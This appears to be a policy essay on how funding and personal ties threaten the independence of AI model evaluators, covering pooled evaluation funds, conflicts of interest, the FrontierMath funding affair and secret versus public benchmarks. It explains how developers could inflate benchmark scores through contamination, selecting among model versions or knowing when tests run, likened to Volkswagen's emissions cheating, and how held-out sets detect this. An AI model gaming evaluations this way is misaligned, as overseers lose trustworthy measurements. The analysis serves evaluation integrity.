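Medicine has the best evidence on how sponsorship affects results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from the medical evidence network Cochrane, gathered 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion in its favour. If half of the studies with other sponsors reported that a product worked, and half reached a conclusion in its favour, the figures for manufacturers' studies would be about 64% and 67%.

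The reviewers found that the sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, and did better on one of them, keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the real drug. The bias must therefore come from something those measures don't cover. For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, choose which outcomes to measure, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results.

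Much of this applies to AI. An evaluator can run every test correctly and still make a model look safer than it is, by testing for last year's risks or by spending two days trying to draw out a dangerous ability when a determined criminal would spend two months. A technical reviewer would find nothing wrong with the tests. A mismatch between results and conclusions is the easiest sign for an outsider to look for, because anyone can read the numbers and check whether the summary is more favorable than they justify.

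These figures may overstate the harm done by payment alone. They come from comparisons of existing studies, so part of the gap could arise because companies sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work. Drug companies also usually design and analyse the trials they pay for, which gives them much more control than Apollo allows its clients. The figures therefore reflect the combined effect of money and control, and a fee without that control would presumably do less harm.

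Of the evidence here, only the Gujarat experiment tests a remedy. Assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central pool and rechecking their work made them more honest. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest average effect that came mostly from the plants that had polluted most. This suggests that honest reports can change behavior, though the plants also had a regulator who could punish them based on those reports.

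The central pool worked in Gujarat partly because a court order required the plants to have an audit, so they could not refuse, and partly because the state had plenty of qualified auditors to assign at random. An AI developer can still turn an evaluator away. A neutral body that chose an evaluator for a virus test at random from the few dozen organisations in the field would also most likely pick one that had no expertise in viruses.

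### How a pooled fund would work

Pooled funding is money collected from several payers and distributed to evaluators by a body that none of the payers controls. Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund of this kind in 2025.

1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, brings the founding members together and provides the first money, perhaps by enlarging the AI Safety Fund it already has.
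2. Each developer pays in a fixed fraction of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the suggested 0.05%, a company that spends $19 billion would owe $9.5 million, and one that spends $100 billion would owe $50 million. Large American companies pay their financial auditors similar amounts. Philanthropists may add to the pot.
3. An independent nonprofit administers the fund and takes advice from industry and from civil society. This should also ease antitrust worries about competitors who pool their money.
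4. The fund sets the entry requirements for assessors, such as a record of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and good internal security. It also keeps a list of approved methods, which it updates as the technology changes.
5. The fund chooses an assessor for each developer and pays it. The developer has to provide enough access, but it neither picks the assessor nor pays the bill.
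6. After a set period with one company, the assessor moves on. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

The fifth step matters most because a developer that dislikes a report still owes the same contribution next year, and the assessor's next job comes from the fund. The developer therefore can't reward a lenient assessor. The proposal also answers experts' complaint to Reuters about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

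If the six companies that signed the White House Accord each paid $10 million to $50 million a year, the fund would receive $60 million to $300 million annually. That is a lot for a field in which METR raised $13.6 million in 2024. But money doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $200 million a year in the Accenture deal, four times the largest contribution in the proposal.

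The formula also needs to change. Capital spending is a natural base for companies that build their own data centres, as Google and Meta do, but a developer that rents its computing power has much less of it. By June, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of $15 billion a year or more. It would owe about $7.5 million if the fund counted that as capital spending, but might owe almost nothing if it didn't, despite selling some of the world's strongest models. Total spending on computing, rented or owned, would be a fairer base.

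A pooled fund could also bring back the old pressures in less visible ways. The developers would supply the first money through their own association and would advise the body that runs the fund. Instead of firing an assessor, a developer could complain privately to the fund's director, so the rules should bar companies from any say over their own assessor and make the fund publish every request to replace one. The largest contributor could also threaten to leave, though having contributors pay several years in advance would weaken that threat. Unless a law or a contract requires a developer to admit whomever the fund sends, the developer still has a veto, and the fund can send only people the developer will accept.

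Rotating evaluators looks difficult at present. Koivula and Tlaie compare it to the rule that listed British companies must change auditors periodically, but those companies can choose among several large accounting firms. If METR had to leave Anthropic after three years, it's not obvious who would replace it, and the successor would spend months learning the company's systems. A fund might do better to start by rotating the people who lead an assessment, then rotate whole organisations once there are more of them.

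The United States did not adopt a pool for audits after the Enron scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and gave the power to hire auditors to a committee of the company's board rather than its managers. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, but they jointly fund, through a compulsory fee, the oversight board that inspects the auditors' work. A similar fund for AI could pay for a second team to recheck a sample of evaluations. This would cost much less than paying for all of them and would supply the rechecks that were part of the package in Gujarat.

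Anthropic has said that evaluation funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and that it pays Accenture directly because the work is urgent. With government funding, evaluators would not depend on developers for money, but they would have to worry about politicians. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has publicly questioned METR's independence, AFP reported. Criticism like that could hurt an evaluator that depended on a federal budget more than it hurts METR now.

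### Are the evaluators only independent on paper?

Sacks pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Joe Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the fullest version of this criticism and applies it to most of the field, targeting the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations behind the September letter. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that these charities set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and that staff move freely between all of them. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

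One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which runs one of the pooled funds that support METR. Another is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" in the middle and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures" at the end. Few people would trust that evaluator's reports on oil spills.

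A related accusation by Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, circulated in September. He claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps pay for METR through the Good Ventures Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim without verifying it. METR's website names neither organisation as a donor, though its list is incomplete. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

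Bak-Coleman expected this sort of reply and thinks it misses the point, and he is right about foundations in general. A foundation that owns shares in a developer has more to give away when the developer does well, even if nobody gets personally richer. Forbes put the stake Moskovitz donated at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. A report that lowered that valuation by 1% would cost the foundation about $77 million, more than METR raised in its record six months. This doesn't show that any such foundation has pressured an evaluator, but evaluators should ask their large donors which AI companies they own shares in and publish the answers so that readers can judge the funding.

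The argument is weaker when it moves from ties to bias. Money from an oil company would presumably push a study of oil spills towards reassurance, whereas donors who fear an AI catastrophe may well push evaluations towards alarm. Former employees can be a company's harshest critics, and Beth Barnes reportedly criticized OpenAI harshly while she still worked there. The tobacco example that Bak-Coleman links to is also a poor match, since the World Health Organization was warning about a foundation that Philip Morris itself funded. A closer comparison would be a health charity whose endowment includes tobacco shares. That would be embarrassing and a reason for questions, but hardly the same as working for Philip Morris.

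There is a subtler kind of bias that his picture does capture. People who share friends, funders and a view of the future will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Statisticians can put a rough number on this. If n evaluators are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their combined judgement is worth about as much as that of

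n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

fully independent evaluators. With 12 organisations and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to 12 / 4.3, or about 2.8. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and organisations that test different things don't have errors to compare. But a reader who sees several members of the forum endorse the same conclusion should count them as two or three opinions at most and look for one from outside the network.

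Outsiders bring other problems. Accenture didn't grow out of effective altruism, but it has a commercial relationship with Anthropic that METR would never accept. Someone with no ties to the industry may not know how to test a frontier model, since much of that knowledge comes from working at a lab. METR already struggles to hire enough researchers, and a ban on former lab employees would rule out some of the best candidates, including its founder, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. So it seems better to add evaluators from other backgrounds, such as universities and government institutes, than to exclude the existing ones.

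Bak-Coleman's remaining argument is that independence depends on whether a reasonable outside observer would see the evaluator as free from undue influence. He quotes METR's own conflict-of-interest policy in support. The policy tells staff to write down the full details of any possible conflict and ask whether, if METR published them, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks the whole network fails that test.

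METR wrote the question for particular staff on a particular assessment, but Bak-Coleman is worried about the organisation's ties. A METR researcher with no shares and no friends at Anthropic could honestly answer no, even if a large donor owned part of Anthropic. The policy doesn't seem to cover that case in the passage Bak-Coleman quotes, and it should. Still, most reasonable people would probably trust METR quite a bit more than Anthropic's assessment of itself, though less than an evaluator with no connections to the industry. METR publishes its remaining conflicts alongside its findings, which helps readers decide how much to discount them. Bak-Coleman would presumably say that the label "independent" influences people who never read the disclosures, and he has a point, since news reports often use the word without mentioning them.

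### Which personal ties to forbid

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) praises METR's candour but concludes that METR isn't meaningfully independent. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and by that standard METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic altogether.

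The accountants' standard is a good one for the individuals who do the work. METR has fewer than 50 staff, but it needed only six for its work with Anthropic, and it should be able to find six who have never lived with anyone there. Extending the standard to everybody in the organisation would be unreasonable, because AI safety is such a small field that no evaluator would be eligible. But recused staff still work alongside the people doing the evaluation. If the conflicted person is the head of the organisation, recusal achieves little, because everyone working on the evaluation wants that person's good opinion.

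Apollo's recusal rule covers only financial interests in the organisation under evaluation. As worded, it would let an employee with OpenAI shares work on an evaluation of Anthropic, and that employee would stand to gain if Anthropic came out of it badly. Such cases will be common because, as Koivula and Tlaie note, evaluators recruit from AI companies, and former employees often can't sell their shares for some time after they leave. Conflicts over future jobs are harder to handle, since a researcher who hopes to work at a lab next year has no holding to disclose. American accounting law deals with part of this problem by barring a firm from auditing a company for a year after someone from the audit team takes a top finance job there.

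The table lists the rules that exist and some stricter ones that a nonprofit could adopt without waiting for a pooled fund.

| Tie | Rule in use | What gets past it | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a developer | Apollo Research recuses the holder from evaluating that developer | Shares in a rival | Holders evaluate no frontier developer until they sell |
| Donations | METR refuses money from frontier employees | Investors and former executives | Publish large donors' known stakes in developers |
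| Free tokens | METR discloses them | Their value | Publish the list price, and buy tokens for everyday work |
| Friends, partners and housemates | METR discloses that strong ties exist | Who has them, and on which report | Keep those people off the assessment |
| A future job | In US accounting, a one-year wait for top finance posts | Other posts, and offers still under discussion | Report any job talks at once, and wait a year before joining |

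Someone also has to apply these rules to hard cases. Under METR's policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, METR's own staff imagine what a reasonable outsider would think. They could instead ask an actual outsider, such as a retired judge or an auditor with no connection to AI, and agree beforehand to publish the answer.

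## Building a benchmark with a developer's money

Rules about shares, fees and friendships protect an evaluator's judgement. But a developer that pays for a benchmark also acquires questions and answers it can use, and a nonprofit can sign these away even if its staff are fully independent. The best-documented example is FrontierMath, which Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money.

### What happened with FrontierMath

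FrontierMath consists of several hundred original mathematics problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, which software can then check. Such problems are expensive to write, and according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could read them and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else.

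Epoch also needed permission to name its funder publicly. It asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only around the time OpenAI launched its o3 model in December, so it left OpenAI out of the November paper. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know that an AI company was funding the work. As Epoch later acknowledged, the contract did not stop it from telling them this, but Epoch had not done so systematically.

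On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the paper the same day, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers. Those details came out in January 2025. Six contributors had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access, and most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

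Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu apologised and wrote that openness with contributors should have been "a non-negotiable part of our agreement with OpenAI". He also disclosed that OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only in a "verbal agreement". He pointed to a held-out set as a further safeguard, but it did not exist yet. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on "the holdout set we are developing", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

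The planned set had 50 problems, and OpenAI would own these too. It would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this was no real test, since he wanted to see how o3 did on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. He was right that the statements matter, because a company that has them can write practice problems on the same topics or pay mathematicians to work out the answers.

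It is quite possible that OpenAI did not misuse the problems. But the arrangement left Epoch unable to show this, and outsiders could not tell whether the 25% score was honest.

### What OpenAI can see now

OpenAI later paid for a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4, adding to the original 300, which make up Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch has made twelve of the 350 public. Ownership appears unchanged, but Epoch now states precisely what OpenAI can see. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, published in 2026, OpenAI had exclusive access to all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and to the solutions of 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions.

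Epoch got better terms for Tier 4 than it had planned in 2025, because it withheld both the statements and the solutions of the other 20 problems. This resolves Romer's objection for those problems, at least the first time a model attempted them.

Epoch also found many more mistakes in the benchmark than it had expected. It originally estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatally ambiguous question or a fault in the answer key or marking program, according to *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 remaining problems, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

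Secrecy probably contributed to this. When a test is public, thousands of people try the questions and complain about the bad ones, but hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI could check these problems. Errors in the answer key can help detect leaks, though. If a model gives the key's wrong answers more often on problems its developer can see than on the others, it has probably been exposed to the key.

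### How much a held-out set can reveal

If the questions a developer has seen are as hard as the held-out ones, and its model has met neither group in training, any gap between the two scores is luck. For n₁ seen questions, n₂ unseen questions and a true success rate p, the standard error of the gap (roughly, its typical size when only luck is at work) is

√( p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

In 2025 Epoch planned a split close to 250 seen questions and 50 unseen ones. With those numbers and a true score of 25%, p × (1 − p) is 0.1875 and 1/250 + 1/50 is 0.024. Their product is 0.0045, and its square root, 0.067, is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, or 6.7 percentage points. Chance produces a gap of more than about two standard errors only one time in 20, so a gap under about 13 points could easily be luck.

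The check could therefore miss a lot of cheating. Memorising an answer raises a model's chance of getting it right from 25% to 100%, so a model that has memorised a share f of the seen answers gains f × 75 points on those questions. It would have to memorise about 44 of the 250 answers to gain 13 points, and the check would still catch it only about half the time. A model that had memorised 20 answers would gain six points, a large difference on a leaderboard, and the check would catch it roughly one time in seven.

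Adding seen questions hardly lowers the threshold, which would still be 12 points with 50 unseen questions and an unlimited number of seen ones. Splitting the same 300 questions evenly between seen and unseen lowers it to 10 points, and lowering it to 8 takes 250 of each. A funder that wants a credible benchmark should therefore expect to pay for many questions it never sees.

The same formula applies to the scores Epoch has published. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the January 2026 figures for GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5 Pro, which count a problem as solved if the model solved it in either of two runs. "Seen" here means that OpenAI has the solutions.

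| Model and problems | Seen | Unseen | Gap in points | Gap that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | −30 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 | −32 | 27 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 11% of 28 | 25% of 20 | −14 | 21 |

The ten-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction contamination would produce, but chance could easily produce a gap that size. The Tier 4 result is more surprising, because all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. The formula puts its Tier 4 gap slightly above the significance threshold, but the formula is only approximate for groups this small. An exact calculation gives about a 7% chance of a gap that large, and about 3% for GPT-5.2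 Pro's gap.

These are successive models from one company, so they aren't three independent tests. Still, the most likely explanation is that the 20 unseen problems happen to be easier. Epoch AI correctly concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", but a comparison like this could hide it. If the unseen problems are 30 points easier, a model could memorise quite a few of the seen answers and still score lower on the seen problems.

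There are two easy remedies. Epoch could choose at random which problems the funder may see, so that neither group is harder except by chance. It could also use other companies' models as a control, since they have seen neither group. If Google's model scored 30 points lower on the problems OpenAI can see than on the rest, and OpenAI's model scored only 10 points lower, the 20-point discrepancy would be a good reason to investigate. Greenblatt's entry served as this kind of control in ARC Prize's table.

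By September 2026 the issue had become less pressing for FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a Tier 4 score of 98%. On the 28 problems OpenAI could see, a single miss would have meant 96%. Unless the score is an average over several runs, 98% requires at least 40 problems, so the test presumably included problems Epoch had held back, and the model must have solved nearly all of them. Contamination therefore can't explain much of the score, but the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

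### Terms to settle before anyone writes a question

Ownership matters most because the owner decides who else can use the questions. Under Epoch's terms, OpenAI's engineers could study a problem their model had failed, but engineers at other companies couldn't. A nonprofit could keep ownership and sell the developer a licence, though the developer would presumably pay less.

Epoch AI chose quite different terms for its next benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath* announcement on open problems. The benchmark started with 14 questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer, and Schmidt Sciences funded the work with a grant. Anyone can read the problems, but Epoch charges for access to the programs that check proposed solutions. It has committed to granting this access uniformly and giving nobody exclusive access. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch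 and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish.

There was no answer key for a funder to see, because nobody knew the answers. In September, Epoch released another 68 unsolved problems, from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, this time using the proof-checking language Lean to grade solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). But an open problem is useful only until someone publishes a solution. Any model can then look it up, so Epoch removes the problem. The original 14 problems were also never meant to produce a score for ranking models. Few fields outside mathematics have unsolved questions whose solutions a computer can check.

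Access to the questions and answers is separate from ownership, and a developer can have good reasons to want access. Its engineers may need to know whether a failure came from the model or from the marking program. A sample of questions is usually enough for this, as are old questions that the nonprofit has retired from the scored test.

**A ban on training** should be in writing, and it should also cover using the benchmark to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each with a true score of 25%, and runs them all on the 237 problems for which it holds the answers. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the best of 20 independent scores is on average 1.9 standard errors above the true score. The developer would pick a version that scored about 30%, even though none of the versions had trained on the problems. The effect is smaller if the versions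 tend to solve the same problems, but it doesn't disappear.

The contract should specify whether the developer may use the questions before the scored run, for example to compare versions or write similar problems. It should also name the people who may open the files. The nonprofit has no practical way to verify whether the developer complies without seeing the training data. But an employee who notices a breach can point to a clause, and a court can enforce it, both of which are much harder with a verbal promise.

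**Disclosure to contributors** has to happen before they start work, because they can't withdraw an idea once the developer has read it. They need to know who is paying, who will be able to read their questions, and what those people may do with them. Epoch AI has promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part, and to publish that information. A nonprofit should refuse any clause that forces it to hide its funder, even for a few weeks, because Epoch had to keep quiet for only about six weeks after launch and that still caused damage.

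Who runs the scored test can matter more than what the developer has seen of the benchmark. A commenter on the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath, while Epoch measured 11%. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives one possible reason for the gap, which is that OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch used a later set of 290.

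That can't be the whole explanation, though. A score of 32% on 180 problems means about 58 solved, and 11% on 290 means about 32. If most of the 180 problems were also among the 290, the model solved far more of the same problems in OpenAI's test than in Epoch's. OpenAI must have given it something extra, such as better tools, more time to think or more attempts. This is legitimate if it shows what the model can do at its best. But readers who see both scores need to know the test conditions, which a contract can require the developer to publish next to any score it announces. It is better still for the nonprofit to run the test itself before release, as Epoch did with GPT-5.4.

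After the June corrections, it seems sensible to add maintenance to the list. Somebody has to find the errors, pay for the corrections and rerun the old models, but the developer's funding usually ends when the benchmark is finished.

### Why a secret test changes what developers train for

A benchmark can mislead even if its questions never leak, because a developer that knows which skills it covers has a reason to neglect the others. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and turn the results into a score. The developer builds its model knowing those rules, and then the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score. The evaluator wants the model to do well on everything society cares about, but knows how to test only part of it. The developer, which has more money and its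 own private tests, often knows about more of it.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer optimises for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that an incomplete fixed list cannot guarantee the best outcome for society. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a secret list, the developer's best strategy is to do well on whatever tasks it thinks the list might include.

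For example, suppose users care equally about coding, mathematics and Swahili medical advice, but the evaluator can test only coding and mathematics. The developer has nine units of effort, and its score for a skill is 100 × √(units ÷ 9), so each extra unit helps less than the one before. If the test is published, the developer puts 4.5 units each into coding and mathematics. It scores 71 on both and zero on Swahili medical advice, so its average is 47. If the test is secret and the developer thinks it is equally likely to cover any of the three skills, it puts three units into each and scores 58 on all of them. The benchmark score falls from 71 to 58, but the average across the skills users care about rises from 47 to 58.

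The evaluator never needed a Swahili question. It only needed the developer to believe that there might be one.

The benefit depends on how well the developer's guess matches what people need. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most 4 × B × TV. B is the largest difference between any two models on a single task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the developer's probabilities and the true importance of each task. If the developer in the example guesses 40%, 40% and 20% instead of a third each, TV is 0.13. The bound is then 53 points, but the actual loss is about two, so the theorem is more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for predicting its size.

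Drawing one task at random would make a useless leaderboard, however. For pass-or-fail tasks and a true score of 25%, ten tasks give a standard error of 14 points and 100 tasks give 4. But the developer learns something from each task the evaluator reveals, and gradually works out what the secret list contains. In the repeated version of the game, the ceiling on the loss grows in proportion to

m / (m + N)

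where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen so far and N is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks, an evaluator that reveals four per round reaches 9% after ten rounds, and one that reveals 32 per round reaches 44%.

Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep correcting the list, using reports of failures from users and regular checks for neglected areas. They simulated this with 400 tasks from an existing benchmark, reduced to eight underlying skills, and an evaluator that could test only four of them. Over 200 rounds, the gap between the developer's model and the ideal one kept growing without corrections, but with them it grew at first and then shrank. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating the list, which is how many real benchmarks work.

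They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but it is a poor guide for a working benchmark. For 400 pass-or-fail tasks, a true score of 25% and an evaluator that corrects a tenth of its task mix each round, it recommends about three tasks, which would give a standard error of 25 percentage points. The formula adds the square of the noise to the unsquared loss from leaks, so it gives noise little weight, though noise matters to people who use a leaderboard to choose between two models.

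The developers in the simulation are mathematical models, and Truong and colleagues concede that what real developers believe about a secret test is hard to measure. Dave and colleagues' simulated market, described earlier, gives some independent support for secrecy.

The game also explains why FrontierMath was unfair, even if nobody cheated. OpenAI could read most of the questions, so the benchmark was close to a published test for OpenAI but a secret one for Google and Anthropic. This gave OpenAI a reason to concentrate on the topics it could see, while its competitors had a reason to improve at mathematics generally. The score table still presented the three companies' results as comparable.

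### Publishing the design and hiding the questions

Completely public benchmarks become less reliable over time. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark built from real bugs in public software projects, also became less reliable, though more slowly. OpenAI gave up on it in February 2026, partly because models had been trained on some of the problems and partly because many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. When a benchmark has both faults, a rising score can mean that models are improving, recalling answers from training, or learning to satisfy faulty tests.

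Completely private tests have the opposite problem, because outsiders have to trust the owner. Truong and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the owner keeps a benchmark's content secret but publishes its design. The content is the questions, the answers and the rules for marking and adding up scores. The design describes what the test is supposed to measure and gives evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

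Each of their AI examples has a weakness. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, which lets anyone check the results but also train on the questions. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards use unpublished questions, but Scale also sells training data to the companies it ranks, so their models may have been trained on similar material. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, constantly gets new questions. But Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the best result, which creates the same selection effect as the 20 versions described above.

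Hiding the marking rules and weights, as the proposal suggests, seems wrong for a benchmark funded by a developer. It makes the test harder to game, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the weights happen to suit the funder. In that case, the nonprofit should publish the weights and accept some gaming. For the questions, Epoch's practice is a reasonable compromise. It publishes its instructions to the model, its code and twelve sample problems, and keeps the other problems private.

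Truong and colleagues also acknowledge a limit of the SAT comparison. A student forgets most of the exam, but a company that hosts its own model receives the full text of every question anyone asks the model.

### Keeping questions from the company that runs the model

A developer and an evaluator each want to hide information, some of which the other needs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the mutual privacy problem in *Position*. The developer wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), its training data and its safety measures, but an evaluator may need to look at these to interpret a result, for instance to learn whether a model solved a problem by reasoning or had seen it in training. The evaluator wants to protect its questions and methods, but the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, and the easiest way to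 get it is to watch what the evaluator does.

The evaluator usually sends its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer can record them. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator may be unable to verify this. This is why ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept another set away from all commercial models.

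FrontierMath has the same weakness. When Epoch's software had trouble connecting to GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch staff ran the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. As a result, the 20 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never received under the contract passed through its servers. OpenAI still lacked the official solutions, and it may well have ignored the questions. But a question is strictly unseen only the first time an evaluator uses it, so a nonprofit that expects to test several models from one company should budget for new questions. Exposure is a greater risk in a biosecurity test, because the questions themselves may contain dangerous information.

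Bucknall and colleagues also worry about developers learning a test's method. Volkswagen's cars detected official emissions tests from details such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran their pollution controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

The main argument against keeping a test secret from the developer is that developers know their own models best. After an early evaluation by METR's predecessor, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behavior if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could give the evaluators more information about the model without learning what the test contains. The evaluators would spend some time rediscovering things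 the company already knows, but independence seems worth that time.

They suggest a few technical solutions, but none was ready for a nonprofit to rely on. Cryptography can already prove some facts about an audit without revealing the model, but they knew of no way to prove that a developer hadn't recorded the questions. Another approach runs the model and the test inside a sealed part of a chip that neither side can read. In an early demonstration, this worked only for simple benchmarks, and the evaluator still had to learn how the model was built.

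The alternative is an intermediary that both sides trust. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long played this role for face recognition, testing companies' software on images it keeps private. On 27 July 2026 it announced a similar programme for AI models, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Developers can volunteer their models for testing on data they can't see during training. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, and covers quantum science, genomics and public safety video.

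Researchers and other experts can also contribute a dataset and a task to NIST. In return, NIST tests leading models on the task and gives the contributors the comparative results. This could suit a nonprofit that wants to know how models perform in its field but doesn't want a developer to own its questions, the way OpenAI owns Epoch's.

In the first of the programme's four phases, NIST will accept only a few outside models and tasks. It has warned that results on so few datasets don't predict general performance, and that publishing a score doesn't mean the government endorses the product. Before handing over its data, a nonprofit should ask where the models will run. If NIST sends the questions to a developer's own servers, the developer could record them, as OpenAI could have recorded Epoch's.

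## Using a nonprofit's field knowledge as test data

FrontierMath works as a test because mathematicians agree on what a right answer is and a program can check it. Much of what nonprofits know doesn't have that form. A farm adviser knows which pesticides the village shop really sells, and a legal aid worker knows which office will act on a complaint. Developers employ few such people, so they depend on partners with this knowledge to tell them what users will ask and what a useful answer contains.

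### What general benchmarks miss

*'AI for Good' Partnerships Can Make AI Better* (Joshi, 2024) describes a model that estimated the weight of cattle. Its makers had trained it on large Western breeds, so it classed healthy Kenyan cows, which are naturally lean, as undernourished. Local herders then lost trust in AI tools. Testing the model on more Western cattle would not have revealed the problem.

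Chatbots can fail in the same way. In Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026), a researcher at AI4Bharat, a laboratory in Madras, wonders whether models built in the West would recognise Indian scams, many of which exploit the country's instant payment system or its national identity number. Scores can also vary a lot between fields. In *BhashaBench V1* (2025), a set of tests on Indian subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76% on law and 60% on Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. A single average would have hidden this gap, though current models presumably do better on both subjects.

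A chatbot's answer can be correct and still useless. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives a hypothetical example in which a woman asks, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a husband who sometimes hits her. She doesn't want him to go to jail. The chatbot replies in English, cites the law on domestic violence and tells her to complain to an official. This answer would pass most benchmarks, but it ignores her main worry. A helpline counsellor in Delhi might have given her a confidential number that is open all day. A legal charity might have explained that a court can order her husband not to harm her without jailing him.

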